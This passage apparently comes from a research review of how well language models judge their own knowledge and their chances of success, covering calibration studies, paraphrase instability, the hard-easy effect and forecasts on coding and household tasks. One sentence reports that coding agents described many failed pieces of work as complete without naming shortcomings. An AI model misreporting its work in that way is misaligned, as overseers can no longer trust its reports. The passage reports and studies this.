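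Another possible measure is the size of the smallest change to a model's activations that would turn a "yes" into a "no". At the last layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the activations by that word's weights. If "yes" and "no" are the two highest-scoring words, the size of the smallest change that makes them tie is the difference between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. Earlier layers have no simple formula, because later layers can amplify or cancel a change.

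In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a related quantity, also at the last layer. They divide a chosen tolerance by a measure of how quickly the output probabilities change as the activations change, which gives an approximate radius within which the probabilities stay nearly constant. This radius doesn't always indicate distance from a flip. Across 309 varied prompts, it tended to be larger when the model spread its probability over many words (a correlation of 0.95) and smaller when the leading word was further ahead of the runner-up (−0.40). A larger radius went with a larger lead only in a separate set of high-confidence prompts (0.62).

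A report flips at the model's own criterion, which may not match the true boundary. A model that wrongly denies a state can be very far from changing its answer, so the distance to a flip depends on the self-report and does not measure distance from the true boundary. It is more relevant to safety, which depends on whether a report could easily have been different. For answers to questions, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) predicted which right answers would become wrong after rewriting by combining the answer's original lead, how far the rewriting moved the activations, and how much the model amplified that movement. A large movement alone was not enough.

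### Limits certified by a solver

In some technical problems, the boundary comes from mathematics or physics. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, set problems about steel beams and spinning disks, and used two independent solvers to compute the limit *c* beyond which each design fails. If the problem states a load or speed *d*, the signed margin is

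*m* = *d* / *c* − 1

A load 30% above the limit has a margin of +0.30, regardless of the model's output. But the certificate applies only to the solvers' exact version of the problem. If the printed numbers are treated as rounded, some small violations become possible designs. The problem also left an assumption about one of the beam's supports unstated, and under the alternative assumption, 14 of the 20 impossible beams in the main test were solvable. The margin also doesn't measure how hard a problem is for the model, which depends on how precisely the model can calculate the limit. Few subjects have a solver that could supply such a margin.

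### Rewording the question

Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases that they had checked for equivalent meaning. They used deterministic decoding, so sampling could not explain any differences. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four systems for reading pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the systems' answers, with no detectable change in accuracy.

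This instability makes it important to specify which wordings count. Kim and colleagues found that two models could correctly answer 62% to 64% of the questions they had previously got wrong under at least one change of wording, instructions or sampling settings. A single right answer is a low bar for knowledge. One model answered the typical question in this group correctly under only 17% of 30 paraphrases, and the other under 13%, both well below a cut-off of one half. The classification of errors became fairly stable with about ten paraphrases.

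Repeating a single wording can make an accuracy estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly under half of its possible wordings and never under the rest. A hundred samples of one wording would give an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%, with no sign of uncertainty. One sample from each of ten randomly chosen wordings would give an estimate centred on 50%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Researchers should therefore average accuracy over wordings when a model reports whether it knows a fact, and repeat a single prompt only when the model's prediction is about that particular prompt.

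Stated confidence can change even more with how a researcher asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. They had set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between formats, but found 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. One reason may be that 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the decisions also conflicted with the numbers. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

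Stated confidence can be well calibrated and still be a poor substitute for a distance measure. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated confidence from the verbal labels with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement among samples was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In nine of the ten model and task combinations, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, which kept the calibration error low but gave little indication of which answers were right.

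## Confidence in answers, from easy questions to hard ones

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic collected nearly all the data needed to plot an error curve, although for another purpose, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They drew 30 answers from a model to each of many trivia questions and treated the share of right answers as the true probability that the model knew the answer. They then trained the model to predict this share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know", and read it from an extra output added to the model rather than from its words. In most analyses, they counted a question as known if more than half of its 30 answers were right, the same boundary as in the treaty example.

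On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often the model succeeded. It also separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. On a story-completion task absent from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.61 and P(IK) was low for almost every item. Neither calibration nor AUROC shows how often P(IK) falls on the wrong side of one half for questions whose true success rate is a given distance from one half, so these results don't settle whether the margin-for-error prediction holds.

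P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly, and still 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly.

In another experiment, they showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it gave that the answer was true. Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. They suggested that a model's own answers may lie near its "decision boundary for validity", or that the model may be overconfident about them. The first suggestion resembles the margin account, but later evidence points to the second. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in answers presented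 as its own with its confidence in answers presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when they were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's. An answer's distance from the boundary doesn't depend on who proposed it, so it can't explain this difference.

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models before post-training. In a brief check, models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, though a single adjustment to their output probabilities largely fixed this. Most later studies test post-trained assistants and ask them to state their confidence, so both the kind of model and the kind of report are different.

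### Eleven models and the hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 how likely their answers were to be right. The questions came from six sets, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on the logic puzzles, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

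Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. But logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that asks only one kind of question. The model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability for each guess.

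For the one-year range, which is the hardest, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 percentage points. For the 20-year range, the easiest, they were underconfident by 11.5 points, with a stated confidence of 80.5% and an actual probability of 92.0%. If we draw a straight line between these two results, the gap shrinks to about 7 points at an actual probability of 50% and disappears at about 66%, so it is smallest for questions of intermediate difficulty.

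Some models lowered their confidence on harder questions much more than others did. Michael and colleagues measured this as a slope, which is how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable probability of success fell. A slope of 0 means roughly that confidence falls as fast as success does, and a slope of 1 means that it hardly falls at all. The slope was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3, which stated an average confidence of about 80% but scored 53%. The five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, and the other six models averaged 0.73.

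LifeEval measures calibration by comparing stated confidence with a known probability, which avoids the problem of chance in single outcomes. However, that probability comes from variation in human lifespans, not in the model's answers, so a model that guessed the same age every time would still face the same odds. It could state the right confidence from life tables alone, without any information about itself. The test also makes difficulty easy to see because the range is part of the question, whereas a question about an obscure treaty need not show whether a particular model can answer it.

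### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that the hard-easy effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose half of a model's questions are hard and half are easy, and it answers 20% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones correctly. Before answering, it has an internal reading that correctly classifies a question as hard or easy three times out of four. When the reading is "hard", the model's chance of success is 35%, because a quarter of these questions are really easy. When the reading is "easy", the chance is 65%. A sensible model would report these figures as its confidence, and it would be perfectly calibrated.

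On the questions that really are hard, the model states 35% for three quarters of them and 65% for the rest. Its average is 42.5%, which is 22.5 points too high. On the easy questions it averages 57.5%, which is 22.5 points too low. Grouping the same answers by actual difficulty therefore shows a large hard-easy effect, even though the model has no calibration error. This is regression to the mean, in which noise pulls the average report towards the middle.

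Good calibration in one study can therefore coexist with a hard-easy effect in another. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams and groups their answers by how uncertain the models said they were. Answers with the lowest stated uncertainty were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. These results don't show how confident the models were on the hardest questions.

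Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because by itself it leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy. The two were nearly equal for the reasoning models on LifeEval, which stated an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%. But the other models stated 66.5% and scored 52.8%. Some of this excess may come from suggestibility. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asked for a model's confidence in ten different claims about each question and added up the results. The totals tended to be higher for questions that the model had answered wrongly. If a model that lacks the answer gives high confidence to whichever claim it is shown, it will be most overconfident on the questions it is least able to answer.

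### Large gaps and wrong-side reports

The margin principle is about whether a yes-or-no description is true, so the relevant error is a report on the wrong side of the boundary. A report can be far from the true probability and still be on the right side. For example, if a model reports a 34% chance of success when its true chance is 10%, the error is large, but the report still correctly implies that the model will probably fail. The hard-easy effect, in which the gaps between reported and true probability are smallest at medium difficulty, therefore doesn't refute the margin account.

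The table shows how much the two measures can differ. It takes average stated confidence from the straight line through the two ends of LifeEval and assumes that individual reports vary around that line with a standard deviation of 15 points. The boundary is one half.

| Actual probability of success | Average stated confidence | Gap in points | Reports on the wrong side of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
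| 10% | 34% | +24 | 15% |
| 30% | 46% | +16 | 39% |
| 45% | 54% | +9 | 61% |
| 55% | 60% | +5 | 26% |
| 70% | 68% | −2 | 11% |
| 90% | 79% | −11 | 2.5% |

The gap is largest for the hardest questions, but wrong-side reports are most common just below the boundary. They are also more common below it than above it, as with a displaced criterion. The assumed spread produces part of this result, so the table isn't evidence that real models behave this way. A model like Claude Haiku 3, which states about 80% confidence whatever the question, would be on the wrong side for every question below one half, including the hardest. The averages that Michael and colleagues report are compatible with a margin for error in some models and no margin in others.

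*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), a study of people, reports a pattern closer to the margin prediction. Participants cast a vote whose right answer depended on how well they would do on a test compared with others. Those who got every question right or every question wrong judged themselves slightly more accurately than those in between. A vote is a yes-or-no report, so the study measured misclassification around a cut-off. But each person took the test only once, and chance alone would produce more mismatches among people close to the cut-off.

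### Ranking hard questions in English and African languages

The results of Ghosh and colleagues showed that confidence can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers use a ranking metric such as AUROC to measure how well confidence separates the two.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. When confidence was measured as the probability that seven models gave to their chosen option, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. For stated confidence, it was 0.71 and 0.54. The models were also about half as accurate in the African languages, so the difference could have come from the languages themselves or from the questions being harder for the models in them.

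To separate the two, Grimbly scored each English question by how often up to 5,226 other models had got it wrong. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the English AUROC fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. When he kept only enough hard English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages, the gap between the languages almost disappeared. Discarding right English answers at random left the gap unchanged, so having fewer right answers doesn't alone explain this result. When he instead matched questions by their English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of English difficulty, so we can't tell from this comparison whether their confidence is weaker there or the questions are harder for them.

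In Grimbly's results, performance is again worst on the hardest questions. However, a low AUROC within a narrow band of difficulty is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. If a model had a 40% chance of answering each question in a band correctly and knew this perfectly, it would state 40% every time, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The difficulty score also comes from other models, so it doesn't measure how far a question is from the boundary for the model being tested.

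The finding that the models answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly is more informative for the margin account. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked, its sampled accuracy is zero, so high confidence is an error as far below the boundary as possible. Repeated sampling could show how many of the confident errors come from questions the model always gets wrong in the same way.

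Adjusting the confidence scores to match accuracy in each language improved calibration but did not change the order in which the scores ranked the answers. The calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But a model that answered only the questions it was most confident about, while keeping its error rate at the English level, could still answer only about 7.5% of the African-language questions. With a perfect ranking of the same answers, it could have answered 51%.

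### Difficulty ratings in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level problems in microeconomics, each with a single verified answer. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185. The next table groups the model-problem pairs by rating. "Never solved" means the model failed all ten attempts.

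| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy | Never solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The models recognized the hardest problems to some extent, but in the lower half of the ratings, rated difficulty had almost no relation to success. The study measures how well the ratings rank problems by difficulty. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any probability of success, so the ratings can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, and they have no cut-off at which "hard" becomes "I can't solve this".

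The model never solved 14.2% of the pairs in the group rated easiest, which is the most important result for the margin account. If we interpret a low difficulty rating as a claim that the model can solve the problem, which goes beyond Akimitsu's own analysis, about 80 of these claims are false, with observed success rates of zero, far below a boundary of one half. The ten attempts varied little, because the sampling settings were chosen to minimize randomness and the prompts differed only in whether they asked for an explanation. The true success rates in more varied conditions may therefore be somewhat above zero.

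Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. Accuracy fell by 12.3 points, so the ratings should have risen if they tracked ability. Instead, they fell by about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, a marginally significant change (*p* = 0.07). There is no sign that the models detected the loss of accuracy.

### ConfidenceBench and AwarenessBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 models and scored their stated probabilities with the Brier score. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect a score of 0.1875, and lower is better. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, while five of the 15 did worse than the calibrated guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

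The Brier score combines calibration, ranking and chance variation in single outcomes, so it isn't a direct test of the margin prediction. Results by question type are more helpful. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions such as which word comes fifth in a chapter of a well-known novel. Nearly all its reports were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so in practice they were close to yes-or-no answers. The strongest models made a different error on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They stated about 25% even though they guessed right considerably more often. This is underconfidence, but 25% is still on the correct side of one half as long as the guesses succeed less than half the time.

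*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures misclassification. In one of its 15 tasks, a model answers a difficult question and then says "yes" or "no" when asked whether it knows how to solve the problem. It scores a point for "yes" after a right answer or "no" after a wrong one. But this score depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 20% of the questions right and always says "no" would score 80% without telling the questions it can solve from those it can't. The score also compares each report with a single attempt and doesn't separate questions by difficulty, so it can't show whether wrong reports cluster near the limit of what the model can solve.

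Another task in the benchmark measures calibration. Li and colleagues combined tasks like this one into broader scores for 18 models and three groups of people. On self-awareness, even the lowest-scoring group of people was 50.6% ahead of the median model. The comparison is hard to interpret because the human score includes an assumed 100% for recognizing one's own writing, based on a pilot with three participants.

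### The missing comparison by question

No published study appears to plot the gap between a model's stated confidence and its sampled accuracy question by question. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models to be consistent with themselves, does define a score, "question-conditioned calibration", for how closely the probability of success a model states before answering a question matches its sampled accuracy on that question. The expected score is highest when the model reports its true belief. Plotting the gap against sampled accuracy would show how it changes from easy questions to hard ones, and counting how often stated confidence and sampled accuracy fall on opposite sides of one half would test the margin prediction.

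Some studies group answers by stated confidence instead. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence accurately, which reduced its average calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05. On one set of factual questions, the trained model still made some mistakes with moderate confidence. These mistakes alone don't show a margin for error, because grouping answers by stated confidence differs from grouping them by sampled accuracy, as the example of the perfectly calibrated model shows.

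Other work suggests that the models have some information about individual questions that barely shows in their reports. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the correlation between a question's difficulty and the average confidence of several models was 0.50 across 524 questions. But each model gave its maximum confidence on all but 3% to 13% of its answers, so the ranking of questions by confidence depended on those answers.

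Borderline cases also produce only small changes in stated confidence. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had three small models make scoring decisions in an educational assessment. The models' confidence was 1.4 to 7.6 points lower on decisions where human raters disagreed than on unanimous ones. Disagreement among people is a reasonable sign that a case is close to a boundary, but it doesn't show how close the case is for the model.

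A first version of the missing curve may be possible without new experiments. Akimitsu's study has ten attempts and a separate self-report for each of more than 2,000 pairs of model and problem, and these could be grouped by success rate instead of by rating. But with only ten attempts per pair, a measured success rate of one half would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, even if the attempts were independent. Someone would also have to decide, without looking at the results, which difficulty rating counts as a claim to be able to solve the problem.

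## Predicting success at the edge of ability

A task is at the edge of a model's ability if the model completes it in about half of its attempts. If we treat a forecast above 50% as a claim that the model can do the task, the margin account predicts that false claims will mostly be about tasks just below the edge and will be rare for tasks the model almost never completes.

A model can judge its success before, during or after an attempt. A forecast made beforehand concerns the success rate over all the attempts the model might make. After an attempt, the outcome is fixed, and the ideal report is a correct "yes" or "no". Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the success rate "capability calibration" and agreement with a single outcome "response calibration". Sampled accuracy therefore measures distance from the boundary for forecasts,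 but not for reviews of one finished attempt.

### Coding tasks and one-dollar contracts

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and asked how likely each model was to solve each task in one attempt. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

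The second experiment offered each model nine work contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid one dollar for a correct solution and cost one dollar for a wrong one. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the conversation. The experiment used 512 sequences to cover every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Across these sequences, half of the contracts came from a pool of 271 tasks that every model had solved, and half from 193 that every model had failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even, and a perfect judge would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

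Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract, it accepted about half the time, and its profits had risen. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its AUROC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made almost no profit. No model's average forecast fell to 50%, even after repeated failures.

Profits can rise in this way without any improvement in telling tasks apart. Let *H* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and *F* the share of unsolvable ones. Because half the contracts are solvable,

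expected profit per contract = (*H* − *F*) / 2

A model with a *d′* of 1 (an AUROC of 0.76 in the noise model) and a low criterion might accept 98% of solvable contracts and 84% of unsolvable ones, and earn about 7 cents per contract. If it raises its criterion until it accepts half of all contracts, it accepts 69% of the solvable ones and 31% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 19 cents per contract with the same sensitivity. Barkan and colleagues attribute most of the gains of the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to raising the criterion in this way. The instructions told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, which may have encouraged this change.

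Barkan and colleagues also asked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. They could predict nearly all of each model's decisions from whether its stated chance of success was above a cut-off, which could vary with the money earned so far. An agent interested only in average profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models' cut-offs were higher, as a risk-averse agent's would be. For example, someone who minds losing a dollar twice as much as they enjoy gaining one should require a chance of at least two thirds. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts, but poor because the forecasts were inflated.

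This conclusion depends mainly on the models having consistent cut-offs. Any cut-off between 0% and 100% fits some preference for more money over less, so finding such a preference is not a further test. The models also wrote each forecast and decision on the same line, which makes some consistency unsurprising. A high cut-off might reflect risk aversion, but a model that partly discounted its own inflated forecasts would behave the same way.

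The main limitation for the margin account is that few of these contracts are likely to be at the edge of ability. The 50% describes the mix of tasks, not the success rate on any one of them. A task that every model failed is probably well beyond each model's ability, although luck could have affected each result. Since GPT-4.1 made almost no profit, it must have accepted solvable and unsolvable tasks at nearly equal rates, so its false claims extended to tasks far from the edge.

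### Confidence during and after an attempt

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as models worked, and tested this in their third experiment on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They asked ten models to forecast their chance of success after every tool call, up to a limit of 70, and again after submission. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped them rank tasks by likelihood of success, but they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. The forecast after submission separated successes from failures significantly better than the first forecast in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

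Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts and reviews on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate, so the estimates are self-reports only in the sense that they concern what the same model can do. Before the attempt, the forecasting copy could read the project's files but not change or run them. Afterwards, the reviewing copy read the finished patch. In a third condition, the researchers told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating.

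| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

In all three models, forecasts made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did. With only 100 tasks, none of the three differences is statistically significant, but their direction is surprising because a perfect reviewer could reach an AUROC of 1, while a perfect forecaster generally can't. A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, for example, a perfect forecaster would score 0.83.

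Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, a model had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the attempt, the estimating copy gave a 45% chance of success because the work required the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After reading the patch, it found the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Looking for bugs should counteract this effect, and it did raise the AUROC of Gemini and Claude reviews, though again not significantly. It lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount on working and failing patches, which changes the criterion without improving sensitivity.

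The models' estimates changed in a similar way while they were working. Claude's average estimate was too high a quarter of the way through (58%) and too low at three quarters (17%). Its estimates were nearly the same for attempts that later succeeded and those that later failed.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) notes that the tests a coding agent writes for its own work can also mislead it, because they follow the agent's reading of the instructions and can confirm a misreading. Agents reported between 26% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 82% (Grok 4.7) of their failed pieces of work as complete without naming any shortcoming.

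But reviews are sometimes better than forecasts. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that confidence stated after answering a question is usually slightly better calibrated and more predictive than confidence stated beforehand, with the largest gains in mathematics. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process images and text on 100 household tasks in simulated rooms. Before each task, the model predicted which requirements it would meet, and afterwards it judged which it had met. The later judgments were more accurate for all eight models, although still too optimistic.

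The difference may be due to the evidence available at the end. A model can see from the final image whether a key is on the table, but a reviewer who can't run a patch has only the code. Visible evidence doesn't always help, though. In one run of *EmbodiedMonitor*, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread that it was supposed to eat. The model inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence even though the bread was visible on the floor.

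Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Early on, "nothing yet" is usually the right answer. Later, the agent has met some requirements but not others, and may have undone earlier work, so its state is harder to judge. This loosely fits the margin account, but many of the mistakes were not close calls. For example, 71% of GPT-6 Luna's false reports of progress came from acting on the wrong object.

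### Predictions about kinds of task

A model might know roughly where its abilities end even if it can't predict whether an individual attempt will succeed. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that take both images and text to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or judging depth. The 26 open models in this comparison overestimated their accuracy, predicting 84% on average and achieving 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated theirs, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

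The open models were also poor at predicting which tasks would be harder. Their forecasts identified the harder of two kinds of task only 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its overall accuracy almost perfectly (86% against 87%), but the kind of task it expected to do worst on was one of its best, at 94%.

Kim and Moon also varied difficulty directly. When they increased the number of objects to count from 1–3 to 21–50, 22 of 27 open models predicted almost the same accuracy, although their actual accuracy fell. For blurred images, most models predicted a larger fall in accuracy than occurred. The forecasts therefore weren't too high by a constant amount. Some of the information missing from the forecasts was available once the models began answering. The probability they assigned to their own answers on five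 questions of each kind matched their particular strengths and weaknesses better than their forecasts did, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.12.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found somewhat better ranking when they asked 15 models to sort groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Larger models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models with and without reasoning scored about the same (68.3% and 68.7%). But the test counted wrongly answered questions as harder than correctly answered ones, and when two questions had the same result, it counted the one whose answer took more tokens as harder. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so only about a fifth of pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer if results were independent.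 Most of the score therefore reflects predictions of answer length.

Ezra and colleagues also asked the models to write a question that they would probably get wrong, together with the right answer. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they could answer. One small Llama model proposed asking for the capital of France. The request was hard to meet because a model that can supply the answer can usually give it when asked, but a question about the exact time when the model wrote it, for example, would have qualified.

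### A displaced criterion or a cluster at the edge

The general overconfidence in these studies resembles a criterion set below the true boundary. Kaddour and colleagues found the asymmetry that such a criterion would produce. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

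Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. After they removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. It settled two of the 42 problems with forecasts of 50% to 59%, which it placed closest to the edge of its ability, and three of the eight with forecasts of 80% to 89%. Its AUROC was 0.71, so its forecasts were somewhat useful for ranking the problems, even though it badly misjudged where its ability ended. The list included no problems with forecasts below 50%, so the study could not detect false denials.

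However, an average gap doesn't show where the errors fall. For example, two models might both have success rates of 5%, 35%, 65% and 95% on four equal groups of tasks. If one forecasts 25%, 55%, 85% and 100%, and the other forecasts 66% every time, both are about 16 points too high on average. The first wrongly forecasts a better-than-even chance of success only on the 35% tasks, just below the edge, as we would expect from a displaced criterion. The second also makes this error on the 5% tasks, far below the edge.

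The two models would differ in ranking, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Kaddour and colleagues found values of 0.51 to 0.64, which are closer to the second, although AUROC would also be low if most of their tasks lay near the edge. Results from another set of coding tasks suggest that many failures lie farther from it. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Agents often submitted a plausible patch on all five runs of a task and failed every time by repeating the same misinterpretation. This pattern covered 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large shares, although five failures don't prove that a task is beyond a model's ability, since a model with a 40% success rate would fail five times in a row about 8% of the time.

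Correcting the overall level of confidence doesn't settle the question either, because the correction can work equally well on a displaced criterion and on reports that contain almost no information. For each model and type of judgment, *EmbodiedMonitor* fitted a curve that raised or lowered stated confidence without reversing the order of any two judgments. This reduced the average calibration error of forecasts made before the tasks from 14–55 percentage points, depending on the model, to 7–13, as we would expect if the criterion were displaced. But the same method reduced the error of Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgments about whether an action had changed anything from 20 points to 0.03, even though the model's confidence barely separated right judgments from wrong ones. The adjusted confidence was nearly constant and matched the model's average accuracy.

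Plotting the rate of false claims against the success rate could distinguish a displaced criterion from forecasts unrelated to ability. With a displaced criterion, false claims would be concentrated just below the edge and rare on tasks the model has almost no chance of completing. If forecasts were unrelated to ability, false claims would be equally common at every success rate below the edge, down to zero. The plot requires many attempts at each task and a separate forecast.

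*Blind Spots* collected the necessary data by giving three models 189 command-line tasks from two benchmarks, with up to 32 attempts and five advance forecasts per task. It reports the average gaps between forecast and actual success and the distribution of success rates, but not the forecasts grouped by success rate. On the easier benchmark, the gaps were 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2 and 22 and 38 for the two small models. On the harder one, they were 15, 24 and 41. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but not by enough, which is the hard-easy effect again.

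The few results for single tasks include an error far from the edge of ability. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts, so its true success rate was probably below 9%. GLM-5.2 also forecast 88% for this task and succeeded 26 times. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. Two tasks can't establish an error curve, but they show that Qwen3.5-9B also makes false claims away from the edge and that its forecasts vary between tasks.

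The full data should contain enough intermediate cases for a first test. On the easier benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42% of its attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once, so it must have solved many of them only some of the time. With 32 attempts per task, a measured success rate of one half has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to separate tasks near the edge from those the model almost never completes.

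## The threshold between answering and abstaining

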